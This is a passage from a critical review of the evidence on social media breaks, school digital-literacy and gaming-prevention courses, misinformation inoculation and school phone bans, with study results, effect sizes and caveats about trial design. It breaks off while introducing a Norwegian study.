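A 2026 meta-analysis, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, is more favourable. It pools 35 studies with 7,160 participants and finds improvements of 0.22 for depression, 0.19 for anxiety and 0.36 for wellbeing, although the wellbeing figure could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.63. It also estimates that a short worldwide reduction in use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. Most of the trials lasted one to three weeks and enrolled college-age people, so their average is weak evidence for a worldwide estimate.

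*The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covers only trials in which people gave up social media completely. Across these trials, there was no significant change in positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*. Abstinence might do less good than a limit because it also removes contact with friends. But the analyses used different trials, so their results are only roughly comparable.

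The analyses also disagree about whether longer breaks work better. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues found benefits in Ferguson's studies after accounting for the length of the breaks (*Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*), and the 2026 meta-analysis also links longer trials to larger improvements in depression. Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern, and the abstinence review found no link between length and effect in breaks from one day to nearly a month. Few trials lasted longer than four weeks, so the data can hardly show what happens after six months, which is what matters to a family.

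The largest experiment, the 2020 Facebook and Instagram study, analysed 31,282 people. That is several times more than either Burnell and colleagues or the 2026 meta-analysis counted in total, so neither can have included it. Its estimates of 0.060 and 0.041 are well below the averages those two reported. Allcott and colleagues compared their results with seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The weighted average effect in those experiments was 0.11, and the largest, 0.47, came from a study of 140 people.

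Small trials often overstate effects, because those that find nothing are less likely to be published. The 2020 figures may also somewhat underestimate the effect of quitting, because the control group had taken a week off too and participants gave up only one platform. For adults who actually cut down for a few weeks, the evidence suggests a gain of between 0.05 and 0.2, probably nearer the lower end because the 2020 experiment was large.

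### Trials with children and whole families

Every study that Burnell and colleagues pooled used college students or other adults, with an average age of about 23. *We don't know how social media bans will affect youth* similarly notes that the experimental evidence in general leaves out the young people whom bans would cover. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence*, the lawyer Paloma Llaneza noted that Candice Odgers, who supervised the paper, sits on a YouTube advisory committee. Readers should know about that role, but it doesn't change the gap in the evidence.

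A Danish trial comes closest to what a family might do at home, because parents and children gave up their screens together. Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024), in *Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents*, analysed 89 families with 181 children, aged about nine on average. Half the families handed over their smartphones and tablets for two weeks and limited leisure screen use, including television, to three hours a week per person. Their children's scores on a questionnaire about emotional and behavioural difficulties improved by 1.67 points more than those of the other children, an effect size of 0.53.

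That is several times the effect in the adult experiments, but it may be overstated because the parents who answered the questionnaire had just put two weeks of effort into the attempt. The parents were also not looking at their own phones, which may have helped the children as much as losing their own screens. Still, families can control a nine-year-old's screens far more completely than a fifteen-year-old's, so the measure plausibly works best at the younger age. The trial cannot show whether the improvement lasts beyond two weeks.

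The evidence for teenagers is much thinner. *A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence* enrolled 82 British pupils aged 13 to 18. For 21 days, 26 of them gave up smartphones and social media, 26 did the same but had a basic "brick" phone, and 30 carried on as usual. Only 13% dropped out, so teenagers can evidently get through three weeks of this.

At the end, one or both of the groups without smartphones showed tentative improvements in sleep duration, daytime sleepiness, depressive symptoms, stress and working memory. Two months later the improvements had gone. The pupils reported boredom and fear of missing out, and some had trouble with everyday tasks they relied on a smartphone for.

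The trial had too few pupils for any one of these results to be reliable. With 26 pupils in one group and 30 in the other, a trial has the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size is about 0.75 or larger, more than ten times the Facebook effect in adults. The team also measured many outcomes, some of which would differ between the groups by chance. The trial was a pilot, meant to find out whether a larger trial is feasible, and it succeeded at that.

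*Swiped*, a feasibility study in which young adolescents gave up smartphones and social media as a group, had similar results. Sleep and attention improved, and anxiety decreased. But the improvement in sleep was not significant when measured by wearable devices, and working memory did not change, unlike in the pilot.

### The British government's home pilots

In 2026 the British government paid the research company Savanta to find out how families cope with restrictions. For *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), Savanta interviewed 309 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents, ran a one-month trial in May, and then interviewed 307 of them again. One group limited each social media app to 15 minutes a day, another blocked the apps from 9pm to 7am, and a third removed them. A control group of 78 households changed nothing. WhatsApp and YouTube stayed available unless parents chose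 to block them.

Savanta presents these pilots as qualitative research, and they were not randomised. Recruiters explained the options and put each household in the group it felt most comfortable with, so a difference between the groups may come from the kind of family that chose each rule. Some families who could not keep to their rule followed another group's instead, and nobody monitored actual use. The interviews do show how restrictions succeed or fail in ordinary homes.

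| | Kept fully | Mostly kept | Not kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes per app | 32 of 75 | 28 | 15 |
| 9pm to 7am curfew | 53 of 81 | 23 | 5 |
| Apps removed | 51 of 73 | 19 | 3 |

Families found the curfew the easiest to enforce and were the most likely to continue it afterwards, but full adherence was similar for removing the apps (70%) and the curfew (65%). Once a parent had deleted an app and blocked it from being reinstalled, there was little left to argue about. The 15-minute limit caused a new argument every day because it ran out in the middle of conversations. Some parents granted extra time and then forgot to restore the limit.

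The curfew seemed to improve sleep the most, which makes sense because it was the only one of the three that directly targeted night-time use. Many teenagers used their apps more just before nine or first thing in the morning. The curfew changed little in families that already collected phones at bedtime.

Removing the apps reduced social media use the most, but it also disrupted teenagers' social lives the most. Losing Snapchat was the hardest part, because friends made their plans there and many teenagers did not have their friends' phone numbers for WhatsApp. Parents described arguments and agitation in the first week, often followed by a calmer household. These teenagers were usually the only ones among their friends with a restriction, so a rule for everyone might isolate them less.

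Teenagers in all three groups commonly switched devices, going online on laptops, the family tablet or an old phone. Where social media use fell, the time often went to YouTube, television or games. One parent in the removal group had expected less phone time overall and said, "It just transferred to other places." The pilots didn't measure how much time moved, but these accounts are consistent with the tracking data from adults who left Instagram. A rule on one device or a few apps probably reduces total screen time much less than parents expect.

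### What remains after the trial, and for whom

Several weeks after the 2018 experiment, adults who had taken a break from Facebook were using the app 11 minutes a day less than the control group, or 22% less, and 5% still had their accounts deactivated after nine weeks. They also asked for up to 14% less money to stay away for another month. Either they had broken a habit or they had learned that they missed Facebook less than expected.

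There is hardly any evidence that cutting down use brings a lasting gain in wellbeing, even if the change in behaviour lasts. In the British pilot, the only trial to follow up teenagers, the gains disappeared within two months, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive. Until someone shows otherwise, it seems sensible to assume that any benefit for mood or sleep ends when the restriction does. If so, a curfew that a family can keep for years may do more good than a month without apps, even if the month without apps helps more while it lasts.

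A bigger problem is who takes part. In the 2018 experiment, the 39% of users who wanted $102 or more to leave Facebook were left out of the comparison, though they were presumably the most attached to it. In the 2020 experiment, fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited ended up in the study. Allcott and colleagues weighted their sample to resemble other users in race, political party, education and use of the platform, but they could not correct for willingness to quit. The problem is worse in studies such as *Social media detox and youth mental health*, where 373 young adults chose whether to take a week off. Any improvement could be due to differences between people who wanted a break and those who didn't, rather than to the break itself.

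Teenagers whose parents take away TikTok have usually not volunteered. They may resent the restriction and look for another device, in which case the adult trials overstate the benefit. But the trials could also understate it, because a parent with a passcode can enforce a limit that the Carleton students ignored, and teenagers may be more vulnerable than adults to what the apps do. There is no good basis for deciding which of these effects is stronger. Even in the British pilots, where families had applied to take part and were paid, 23 households did not keep to their restriction.

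### The Bradford trial

A much larger trial in Bradford, in the north of England, could settle some of this. The IRL ("in real life") Trial aims to enrol around 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 from about ten secondary schools, though its public registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), lists a target of 4,500. The trial's co-leader Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, knows of no earlier high-quality study that removed or substantially reduced social media use among healthy under-18s, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*.

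All the pupils install the same app on their phones. In half of the year groups, it limits social media to an hour a day in total and blocks it from 9pm to 7am, for six weeks. In the other half, it only records use. The researchers will therefore be able to measure how much pupils cut down on their phones instead of asking them. The main outcome is anxiety, measured by questionnaire, and the team will also look at depression, wellbeing, sleep and bullying.

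The team randomises whole year groups within each school, so a pupil with a limit will have classmates with the same limit. This should reduce the isolation that teenagers in the government's pilots described. It also reduces the trial's statistical power, because pupils in the same year group tend to resemble each other. If the correlation within year groups is as low as 0.01, a trial of 4,500 pupils has about the same power as one that randomises 1,900 pupils individually. In that case, it could reliably detect an effect of roughly 0.13 standard deviations.

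Teenagers in Bradford use social media for about three hours a day on average, so a one-hour daily limit would cut average use by about two hours if everyone complied. If social media use causes the whole correlation with symptoms in the Manchester figures, that cut would reduce girls' symptoms by about 0.19 standard deviations and boys' by less than half as much. The trial should be able to detect an effect of that size in girls. If it finds no effect despite good compliance, the strongest claims about harm will be hard to defend, but the trial could still miss a benefit as small as the one in the Facebook experiment.

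The trial tests the limit and the curfew together, so it cannot show which of them matters. Pupils can still use a tablet at home, and they know which group they are in. Enrolment runs until March 2027, and the team expects to complete its analysis by the middle of that summer.

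## Trials of digital literacy lessons and gaming prevention

School lessons let pupils keep their phones and try to change how they use them. They also reach children whose parents set no limits. Two recent reviews estimate that such lessons have an average effect on problematic use of about one and a half standard deviations or more, far larger than the effect in any of the home trials. But most of the studies they averaged were very small. Larger trials suggest a modest benefit for pupils who already have symptoms, and little or none for the rest.

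### What the lessons teach

Many programmes start with facts about harm, on the assumption that pupils who know the risks will use their phones less. Others have pupils keep a diary of their use and then make a plan. The diary may surprise teenagers, who tend to underestimate their hours. A plan with a specific rule, such as "no games before homework", is easier to follow than a vague wish to cut down. In a review of health education about internet use, Arana-Rodríguez and Garrido-Fernández (2025) describe a course of ten weekly ten-minute sessions in which pupils heard about internet addiction, discussed the pros and cons of smartphones, recorded their own use and planned how to avoid problems.

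Other courses borrow from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on habits of thought and behaviour. They assume that pupils lack skills more than knowledge. A boy who plays games whenever he is worried about school, for example, practises another way to deal with the worry.

Some lessons explain how platforms and games make money, including why feeds never end. Pupils may resent a feature once they learn that it exists to profit from them, and that resentment could motivate them more than a health warning. Inoculation lessons train pupils to spot manipulation.

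### Why the pooled effects are so large

*The effectiveness of school-based interventions to reduce problematic digital technology use* (Žmavc, Horvat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 controlled studies of pupils aged 6 to 19, half of them randomised. The lessons reduced problematic use by an average of 1.47 standard deviations (margin of error 0.98 to 1.97) in the 24 studies that measured it, but reduced screen time by only 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) in the 12 that measured it. If pupils' daily screen time has a standard deviation of about two hours, as it did in a large German trial, that is a reduction of less than twenty minutes a day.

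Eleven studies measured problematic use again later, for example after three months, and the average effect was still 1.13. Only four did so for screen time. Their average effect was again 0.15, but with so few studies the true effect could have been zero.

Žmavc and colleagues also rated internal validity, or how well a study's design rules out other explanations for its result. None of the 17 randomised trials was rated high, and 29% were rated low. The only two studies rated high were not randomised and taught 15 and 12 pupils. The weaker studies did not report larger effects, so the team thinks poor quality is unlikely to explain the results. But nearly every study was rated moderate or low, which limits this comparison.

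Study size matters more. When the team corrected for unpublished failures, the effect on problematic use fell from 1.47 to 0.69, with a margin of error from 0.13 to 1.26. The review lists every study's result. As a cruder check, the table below gives simple averages of the effects on problematic use, with the number of studies in brackets.

| | Parents took part | Parents did not take part | All |
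|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 pupils taught | 2.56 (8) | 1.49 (8) | 2.03 (16) |
| 100 or more pupils taught | 0.46 (2) | 0.49 (6) | 0.48 (8) |

The smaller studies report effects about four times as large as those in the bigger ones. Žmavc and colleagues suggest this is because researchers running a small programme can give each pupil more attention. That may be part of the reason, though a school that wants to teach everyone would not have the same advantage.

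The table also weakens the case for the review's recommendation that schools involve parents. Žmavc and colleagues recommend this because programmes that involved parents had twice the average effect, but eight of those ten programmes were small. The two larger ones had effects of 0.82 and 0.09, no better on average than larger programmes without parents. The 0.09 came from Game Over, a course for parents on preventing gaming disorder.

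On average, lessons greatly reduced problematic use but barely changed screen time. Žmavc and colleagues suggest a statistical reason: hours vary so much between pupils that a 20% cut in screen time produces a smaller effect size than a 20% cut in a symptom score. But the two averages also come from largely different studies. Of the 12 studies that measured screen time, 11 had taught more than 100 pupils, and the largest, with 3,610, found an effect of 0.07. Only three studies measured both outcomes. Both effects were small in two of them (0.07 and 0.23 in one, 0.09 for both in the other) and very large in the third, at 1.64 for problematic use and 3.18 for screen time. Žmavc and colleagues excluded the 3.18 as an outlier but kept the 1.64.

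### An effect of −1.88

Arana-Rodríguez and Garrido-Fernández report an even larger effect. Across six studies with 859 adolescents, health education lowered internet addiction scores by 1.88 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 1.11 to 2.64. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average pupil who took the lessons would score below about 97% of those who did not.

Small samples explain only part of this. One study supplied 570 of the 859 pupils, and leaving it out shrinks the estimate only to −1.67, so the biggest study had a larger effect than the rest. But it did not assign pupils at random. The other five studies had a combined 289 pupils, and one with 52 pupils supplied four of the nine comparisons in the analysis. Žmavc and colleagues pooled the same five studies, so the two reviews provide little independent confirmation of each other.

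Recruitment probably inflated the figure too. Four of the six studies chose pupils who were at risk or already had symptoms, and scores vary less in such a group than among all pupils. Because an effect size is the improvement divided by the standard deviation, the narrower spread makes the same improvement look larger. If lessons lower a symptom score by eight points, the effect size is 0.5 in a whole school with a standard deviation of 16 points, but 1.0 in a selected group with a standard deviation of eight. Selected pupils also tend to score lower the next time even without lessons, because some were chosen when their symptoms were unusually bad, but a control group chosen in the same way corrects for that.

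The control groups in all six studies got no lessons, and pupils rated their own symptoms, so only those who had taken the lessons had a reason to report fewer symptoms to please their teacher. Arana-Rodríguez and Garrido-Fernández judged every randomised trial in their review to be at high risk of bias and rated the certainty of the pooled result as low.

They also reviewed ten studies that they did not pool because these had not reported the necessary figures. Two were far larger than any study in the pooled estimate of −1.88. They had 3,328 and 5,101 pupils, together 62% of everyone in the review, and neither found a significant effect on internet addiction. Neither was an ideal test, since the first programme taught general life skills, such as resilience and self-confidence, and the second was the course of ten-minute sessions. In a third unpooled trial, with 1,843 pupils aged about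 12, teachers gave four 90-minute lessons on internet use, gaming and gambling. Addiction scores rose markedly in the control group but not among the pupils who had the lessons.

Lessons may do some good, but −1.88 is not a realistic forecast for any school. That figure comes mostly from small studies that had pupils with symptoms rate themselves and compared them with classmates who received no intervention.

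### Gaming prevention for pupils with early symptoms

The best prevention trials come from Germany and test PROTECT, a course of four 90-minute sessions based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Pupils learn how games and apps become addictive, question the thoughts that keep them playing, and practise solving problems and handling unpleasant feelings.

*Effectiveness of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Intervention in Preventing Gaming Disorder* (Lindenberg, Kindt and Szász-Janocha, 2022) reports a trial of a course based on cognitive behavioural therapy and led by psychologists. The researchers screened 5,549 pupils aged 12 to 18 and enrolled 422 who scored high for compulsive internet use. They randomised whole schools, so that 167 of these pupils took the course and 255 only filled in questionnaires. Over a year, symptoms fell by 39.8% among pupils who took the course and by 27.7% among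 the others.

Symptoms fell by 27.7% among pupils who received nothing, so a trial without a control group would have been misleading. Žmavc and colleagues estimated the effect of the course itself at 0.29.

The course did not clearly prevent disorders. A year later, psychologists interviewed 211 pupils who had no disorder at the start. Six of the 85 who took the course had developed one, as had six of the 126 who did not take it. The trial was too small to show whether the course prevents disorders, because far fewer pupils developed one than the researchers had expected.

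The follow-up trial is the strongest in this field. In *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy vs Media Literacy for Prevention of Gaming Disorder* (2026), Lindenberg, Kewitz and colleagues randomly assigned 1,793 pupils at 44 schools to one of two courses, splitting each class between them. Half took PROTECT, and the other half took a media literacy course of the same length that covered smartphone use, privacy settings, cyberbullying, the law, and the risks and benefits of video games. Local social workers, teachers and school psychologists led both courses. Every pupil got lessons and nobody told them which course the researchers favoured, so any tendency to give self-flattering answers should have affected both groups about equally.

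A year later, the two groups hardly differed. The PROTECT pupils scored 8.8 on the symptom scale and the media literacy pupils 9.4, an effect size of 0.07 that could be due to chance. But in a preplanned analysis of the 205 pupils at high risk when the trial began, the average score fell from 23.7 to 14.7 with PROTECT and to 17.7 with media literacy, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations (margin of error 0.05 to 0.55). Neither course had a noticeable effect on the other 1,588 pupils.

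This trial had no untaught group, so it cannot show directly whether media literacy lessons are better than nothing. Among high-risk pupils who took those lessons, symptoms fell by about 25% in a year, close to the 28% fall among untaught pupils in the earlier 2022 trial. With PROTECT, symptoms fell by 38%, compared with 40% in 2022. The pupils in the two trials differed in age and the researchers selected them differently, so the similar results may be partly luck. Still, they suggest that the media literacy lessons did little for pupils with symptoms beyond what time would have done.

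Even PROTECT's benefit is uncertain. It appeared on the main questionnaire but not on three shorter ones measuring much the same problems, nor on measures of wellbeing or depression. Right after the course, the high-risk PROTECT pupils were, if anything, slightly behind, and they pulled ahead only by the fourth month. In 2022, symptoms had also risen at first. Perhaps pupils who learn to notice their symptoms report more of them for a while. Many trials stop at the last lesson, which would have been too early to detect this gain.

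Pupils rated the media literacy course 7.4 out of ten and PROTECT 6.6, so a school that relied on their feedback would have picked the less effective course. Lindenberg and colleagues recommend that schools screen everyone and offer PROTECT only to those at risk. The trial's results support this, since the 11% of pupils at high risk accounted for more than half of the small average difference between the courses. Screening means telling some thirteen-year-olds that they might have a problem, and the trial did not test how that affects them.

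Few other trials focus on gaming. For their review *Gaming disorder prevention among adolescents in Japan*, Kobayashi, Sasaki and Shimizu (2026) found so little research that they also drew on studies of internet addiction.

### Resistance as an act of independence

Teenagers often find advice about healthy habits condescending. *Wanting to matter and learning to care*, a paper on adolescent development, describes a proposal by the researchers David Yeager, Ronald Dahl and Carol Dweck to appeal instead to adolescents' wish for respect and to values they already hold, such as independence and fairness.

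Christopher Bryan, Yeager and Cintia Hinojosa tested this idea on junk food. According to Chicago Booth's *New study finds simple way to inoculate teens against junk food marketing*, eighth-graders at a Texas school, aged about 13 or 14, read an exposé of how food companies try to hook customers and target poor people and small children. They then defaced food advertisements on iPads to make them "true". One pupil wrote on a picture of the rapper Drake promoting Sprite that he was doing it for the money, according to The Counter's *Teen rebels reject junk food*. The control group read ordinary material about healthy eating.

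In the remaining three months of the school year, boys who had read the exposé bought 31% fewer unhealthy snacks and drinks in the cafeteria than boys in the control group. The result comes from the school's log of every pupil's purchases rather than the boys' own reports, and few studies of persuasive technology have an outcome measure this reliable.

Girls' purchases did not differ between the groups, although girls who read the exposé reacted more negatively to junk food. The researchers note that the ordinary material may also have worked for girls, perhaps because its mention of calories triggered pressure to be thin. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it cannot show whether both texts helped girls or neither did.

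Later evidence on food is less impressive. A trial of a 50-minute session based on the same idea, with 592 adolescents, found that they ate more healthy food, but only in the short term (about one week). The earlier, striking result came from a single school and needs a closer replication than this trial before anyone can rely on it.

The psychologist Brian Galla and colleagues applied the approach to social media in two preregistered experiments with 2,733 American high-school students. One group read a message about the benefits of avoiding social media. A second group read a message that, according to Pittwire (2021), described the tricks companies use to keep people scrolling and presented using social media less as a way to fight back and push companies towards more humane products. A third group read nothing.

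Students who read the second message were more motivated to control their use right afterwards than either of the other groups, and the effect was stronger in girls (*Values-Alignment Messaging Boosts Adolescents' Motivation to Control Social Media Use* (2021)). Three months after the second experiment, these students were still more aware of addictive design. Girls also spent less time on social media, but only by their own account.

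The message about food changed what boys bought, while the message about social media motivated girls more. Perhaps each message worked best on the group more strongly attached to the product, but the difference could equally be due to chance. Until someone repeats both experiments, there is no reason to write separate lessons for boys and girls.

### Inoculation against manipulation

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation in the early 1960s as a mental counterpart to vaccination. People who had seen a weak argument against one of their beliefs, along with its refutation, better resisted a strong attack on that belief than people who had read only supporting arguments.

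*Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical inoculation experiment. Participants rate how sure they are of a true statement, for example about vaccines, then practise refuting a weak version of a false claim and rate their certainty again. They then read a persuasive article against the true statement and give a third rating. If inoculation works, their certainty drops less than that of people who had no practice. The team had 65 people practise by reading, writing or debating with a chatbot. The chatbot gave the most protection after the team adjusted for how easily each person was swayed to begin with. Participants read the persuasive article immediately after practising, so the experiment cannot show how long the protection lasts.

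Newer campaigns teach people to recognise techniques, such as scaremongering, that may appear in claims on any topic. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test of this on social media, an Instagram campaign that showed a 19-second video to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The video warned of posts that play on emotions and gave a made-up example, the headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer".

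One to ten days later, some users saw another invented headline and a two-choice poll question about the manipulation in it. Of the 403 respondents who had seen the video, 60% answered correctly, compared with 38% of the 403 in the control group. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%, though the respondents were probably different people from the same two groups. The gap was about 22 percentage points both times.

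Guessing would have got 50%, so even the viewers did not do especially well. A bigger problem is that the people who answered in the two groups may not be comparable. Instagram's advertising system did not allow true randomisation, and the video group included only people who had watched at least half the video. To get 403 answers, van der Linden and colleagues had to approach 188,137 people in the control group but only 45,285 in the video group, so people in the video group were four times as likely to respond. The video may have made them curious, or people who sit through a video about manipulation may already be more interested in the subject and better at it. The team considers the response bias to be the same in both groups, but the fourfold difference makes that hard to accept.

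The poll also used a single manipulative headline and no honest one, so someone who had learned from the video to suspect everything would have passed. The team cites pooled research in which inoculation did not make people unduly sceptical of credible content, which is reassuring about the method in general.

An earlier YouTube experiment, also described in the Instagram paper, is a better guide to what a short video can do because it randomised viewers. It improved recognition by about 5 to 10 points within a day.

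The five-month result is also surprising because other studies found that inoculation wears off. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments with 11,759 Americans. The effect of an online game was no longer detectable after nine days. After a month, the effect of a text had become uncertain, but a video still worked. In every format, the effect fell fastest in the first few days.

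How much participants remembered was the best predictor of how well they resisted later, ahead of how motivated they felt. A reminder after ten days helped most when it repeated how to spot the trick. In the video experiment, people who got this kind of reminder kept the whole effect for 30 days, while those who got only a renewed warning of the threat kept about 86%. Up to 60% of participants dropped out of one of the experiments, so small differences between reminders are weak evidence. A school that teaches pupils to recognise a trick in September should still go over it again two weeks later. A 30-second clip is enough, since it worked as well as one of nearly two minutes.

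### Does spotting a trick change what people do?

Van der Linden and colleagues did look for a change in behaviour. A link below the poll led to more information about manipulation, and 0.31% of views in the video group resulted in a click, compared with 0.11% in the control group. They take this as a sign that inoculation can alter what people do online. But clicking a link is very different from closing an app, and the threefold difference in clicks may only mean that people in the video group were more willing to engage, since they were also four times as likely to answer the poll.

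For teenagers, the evidence that knowledge changes behaviour is weak. School programmes barely reduce screen time. Girls in the Texas experiment came to dislike junk food marketing but still bought as much junk food as girls in the control group. The students in Galla's second experiment still knew the tricks after three months, but only the girls' own reports suggest that anyone spent less time on the apps. In *rebel with a cause*, Galla tells parents not to lecture about the harms of social media, because teenagers probably know them already and the knowledge doesn't change what they do. He suggests that parents and teenagers watch a documentary about addictive design together instead, but no trial has tested this.

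One likely reason is that persuasive products work in different ways. A scare story works by making readers believe something false, so it fails on those who see through it. An endless feed can keep a girl scrolling even when she knows that the next ten clips will probably be dull and why the app shows them, much as a gambler can know the odds of a slot machine and keep playing. If that is right, learning to spot manipulation should do more to protect people's opinions, and perhaps their spending on things like loot boxes, than to limit their scrolling. Separate experiments are needed to test whether it also protects people from chatbots that argue back.

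The German results fit this explanation. Among pupils with symptoms, the course in which they practised skills worked better than the one that mainly gave information. Practice may help for the same reason a curfew does, by giving the pupil something to do when tempted.

A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could give half the classes in a year group a lesson on addictive design, with a reminder two weeks later, and record every pupil's phone use with an app like the one already running on pupils' phones in Bradford.

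## Before-and-after comparisons of phone-free schools

A school ban takes the phone away for the day, so unlike a lesson, it doesn't rely on a pupil's knowledge or self-control. By 2026, about two-thirds of US states and more than half of all countries had passed laws limiting phones in schools (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, 2026). Strict bans greatly reduce phone use at school, but in the largest studies they hardly change test scores, and it is still unclear whether they improve wellbeing.

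### The rules and how researchers compare them

The most common rule requires pupils to keep their phones out of sight in a bag or pocket. Stricter schools make pupils leave phones in lockers or hand them to staff. Others have pupils lock their phones in fabric pouches, which they carry all day and unlock on a magnetic base when school ends. Some rules cover only lessons, while "bell-to-bell" rules also cover lunch and breaks.

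In a Gallup survey that Allcott and colleagues helped to run in February 2026, 49% of American pupils said their school had a rule that phones be kept out of sight, 16% said it used lockers and 8% said it used pouches. The rule lasted all day for 39%, and 13% had no schoolwide restriction.

American schools that chose phone pouches had much lower test scores beforehand than schools that did not, so simply comparing the two groups would make the pouches look harmful. Researchers can make a better comparison because schools adopt pouches in different years. Suppose one school starts using them in 2023, another in 2025, and a third never does. Researchers can compare the change in each adopter's scores with the change in the third school's scores over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences, and then average the results.

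An older version of this method also compared later adopters with earlier ones, which can bias the result because scores at the early schools may still be changing in response to their own ban. Allcott and colleagues compared adopters only with schools that had not used pouches, weighted to resemble the adopters in size, location, poverty and ethnic mix. Test scores in the two groups had moved together before adoption, which supports the comparison.

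### The American pouch study

Yondr, the leading maker of phone pouches, gave the team records of 4,607 public schools that had bought its pouches since 2014. The main estimates cover only schools that started using them in the school years ending in 2023, 2024 or 2025. The test-score analysis compares 1,777 of these schools with about 40,000 others. The team published its analysis plan in advance.

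The researchers measured phone use by counting the location signals that phones send when apps request their location. During school hours, these signals fell by about 16% in the first year and by roughly a quarter in the third. Pupils' phone use probably fell by more, because the count includes teachers' phones, and a phone in a pouch can still send signals if it is switched on.

Teachers reported a far bigger change. They estimated that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13% after a school adopted pouches. But teachers gave the earlier figure from memory, and use also fell by 25 percentage points at schools without pouches, many of which had tightened their rules in other ways. The pouches therefore account for a drop closer to 23 points than 48.

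Suspensions rose by about 16% in the first year, from roughly 3% of pupils to 3.5% on the team's figures. In a school of 700, that would be three or four more suspended pupils. The rise faded in later years. Schools may have been punishing pupils for breaking the new rule, or pupils without phones may have got into more trouble with each other.

Pupils' wellbeing fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year of using phone pouches. By the third year it was 0.16 standard deviations above its level before the pouches, a larger gain than adults got from leaving Facebook for four weeks in 2018. Zaske (2026) presents this as disruption followed by recovery in *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate*, an account from Stanford University.

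The data don't establish that wellbeing falls at first and then rises with pouches. The third-year gain comes entirely from the schools that adopted pouches in 2023, the only ones to have used them for three years, and their pupils' wellbeing had changed little in the first year. The first-year fall comes mainly from schools that adopted later, and the 2025 group has no second-year data yet. The wellbeing data also cover few schools, because they come from surveys that schools chose to run. Averaged over all the years, wellbeing was about 0.1 lower with pouches, a difference that could be due to chance. The third-year gain is encouraging, but it needs to be confirmed in the schools that started later.

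The evidence on test scores is much firmer. The average effect was −0.002 standard deviations, and the margin of error excludes a gain of more than about 0.008. In high schools, maths scores rose by 0.024, enough to move a median pupil up by about one percentile. In middle schools (ages 11 to 14, approximately), combined maths and English scores fell by 0.012. The team found no clear effect on attendance, pupils' ratings of their own attention, or pupils' estimates of how likely a schoolmate was to bully them online.

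Allcott and colleagues calculated that eliminating phone use at school altogether would raise scores by no more than 0.04 standard deviations, even if pouches had cut pupils' use by only 20%. This assumes that scores rise in proportion to the cut. The calculation addresses the objection that pouches may do little for scores because pupils get round them.

In Ford School's *Lockable phone pouches in schools improve student well-being over time* (2026), Brian Jacob, one of the researchers, suggests that pupils may have switched to other distractions, such as laptops, talking with friends, passing notes and daydreaming. This may be why middle schools did worse. Phone use fell less there, and the team thinks younger pupils may be more likely to replace a phone with another disruption.

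### A gain of 0.01 a year

In *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth*, published in November 2026, Burland, Carminucci and colleagues measured how much each pupil's scores grew between autumn and spring, for about 3.3 million pupils. Strict bans with pouches added about 0.01 standard deviations a year in both maths and reading, which the team equates to one or two weeks of teaching. Fewer pupils also had large losses in reading. State bans seemed to have effects of similar size in 2025–26, but scores in those states may already have been on a different path before the bans.

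NPR's *Does locking up a student's cellphone improve test scores?* (2026) described the pouch study's result as a divergence from earlier results. Barshay's *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* (2026) described the study as the third major American one to find remarkably little benefit. Barshay's description is more accurate, since a gain of 0.01 is barely larger than the 0.008 that the pouch study could not rule out.

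Whether the gains accumulate from year to year matters more. A pupil who gained 0.01 in each of the seven years of middle and high school would finish 0.07 ahead, which would be worthwhile for such a cheap measure. But growth from autumn to spring doesn't show how much pupils keep over the summer. In the pouch study, average scores were no better in the third year than in the first, so there is no sign yet that gains accumulate.

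### Florida's out-of-sight rule

Florida passed the first statewide phone law in the United States in 2023. The law covers only lesson time, but one large urban district made pupils keep their phones silenced and in their bags all day. Figlio and Özek (2025) studied that district in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*. Every school there had the same ban, so they compared schools where pupils had used phones a lot before the ban with schools where pupils had used them little.

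Here too, punishment increased in the first year. The suspension rate more than doubled from one month to the next when the district's one-month grace period ended. Over the first year, suspensions rose by about 12% at high-use schools compared with low-use schools. In-school suspensions rose by about 20%, and by about 30% among Black pupils, with no significant rise among White or Hispanic pupils. Most of the increase had disappeared by the second year, although out-of-school suspensions stayed higher in middle and high schools. A school that introduces a ban has good reason to track which pupils it punishes, because an average can hide an increase concentrated in one group.

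The ban raised scores on the second year's spring tests by 1.1 percentiles overall, and by 1.3 percentiles in middle and high schools. Pupils also had fewer unexcused absences, which could account for nearly half of the gain in middle and high schools.

This is a careful study, but it covers one district with one year of data from before the ban. Saffer (2026) points out in *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* that outcomes at schools with high and low phone use may have been following different trends anyway, for example because of family income. The national pouch study found no improvement in attendance, so the explanation based on absences may not apply elsewhere.

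### Norway, England, Sweden and Spain

The most favourable European evidence comes from Norway, where schools set their own phone rules. For *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health*, Abrahamsson (2024) asked middle schools when they had introduced theirs and linked the answers to national records of pupils who finished middle school, at about 16, between 2010 and 2018.

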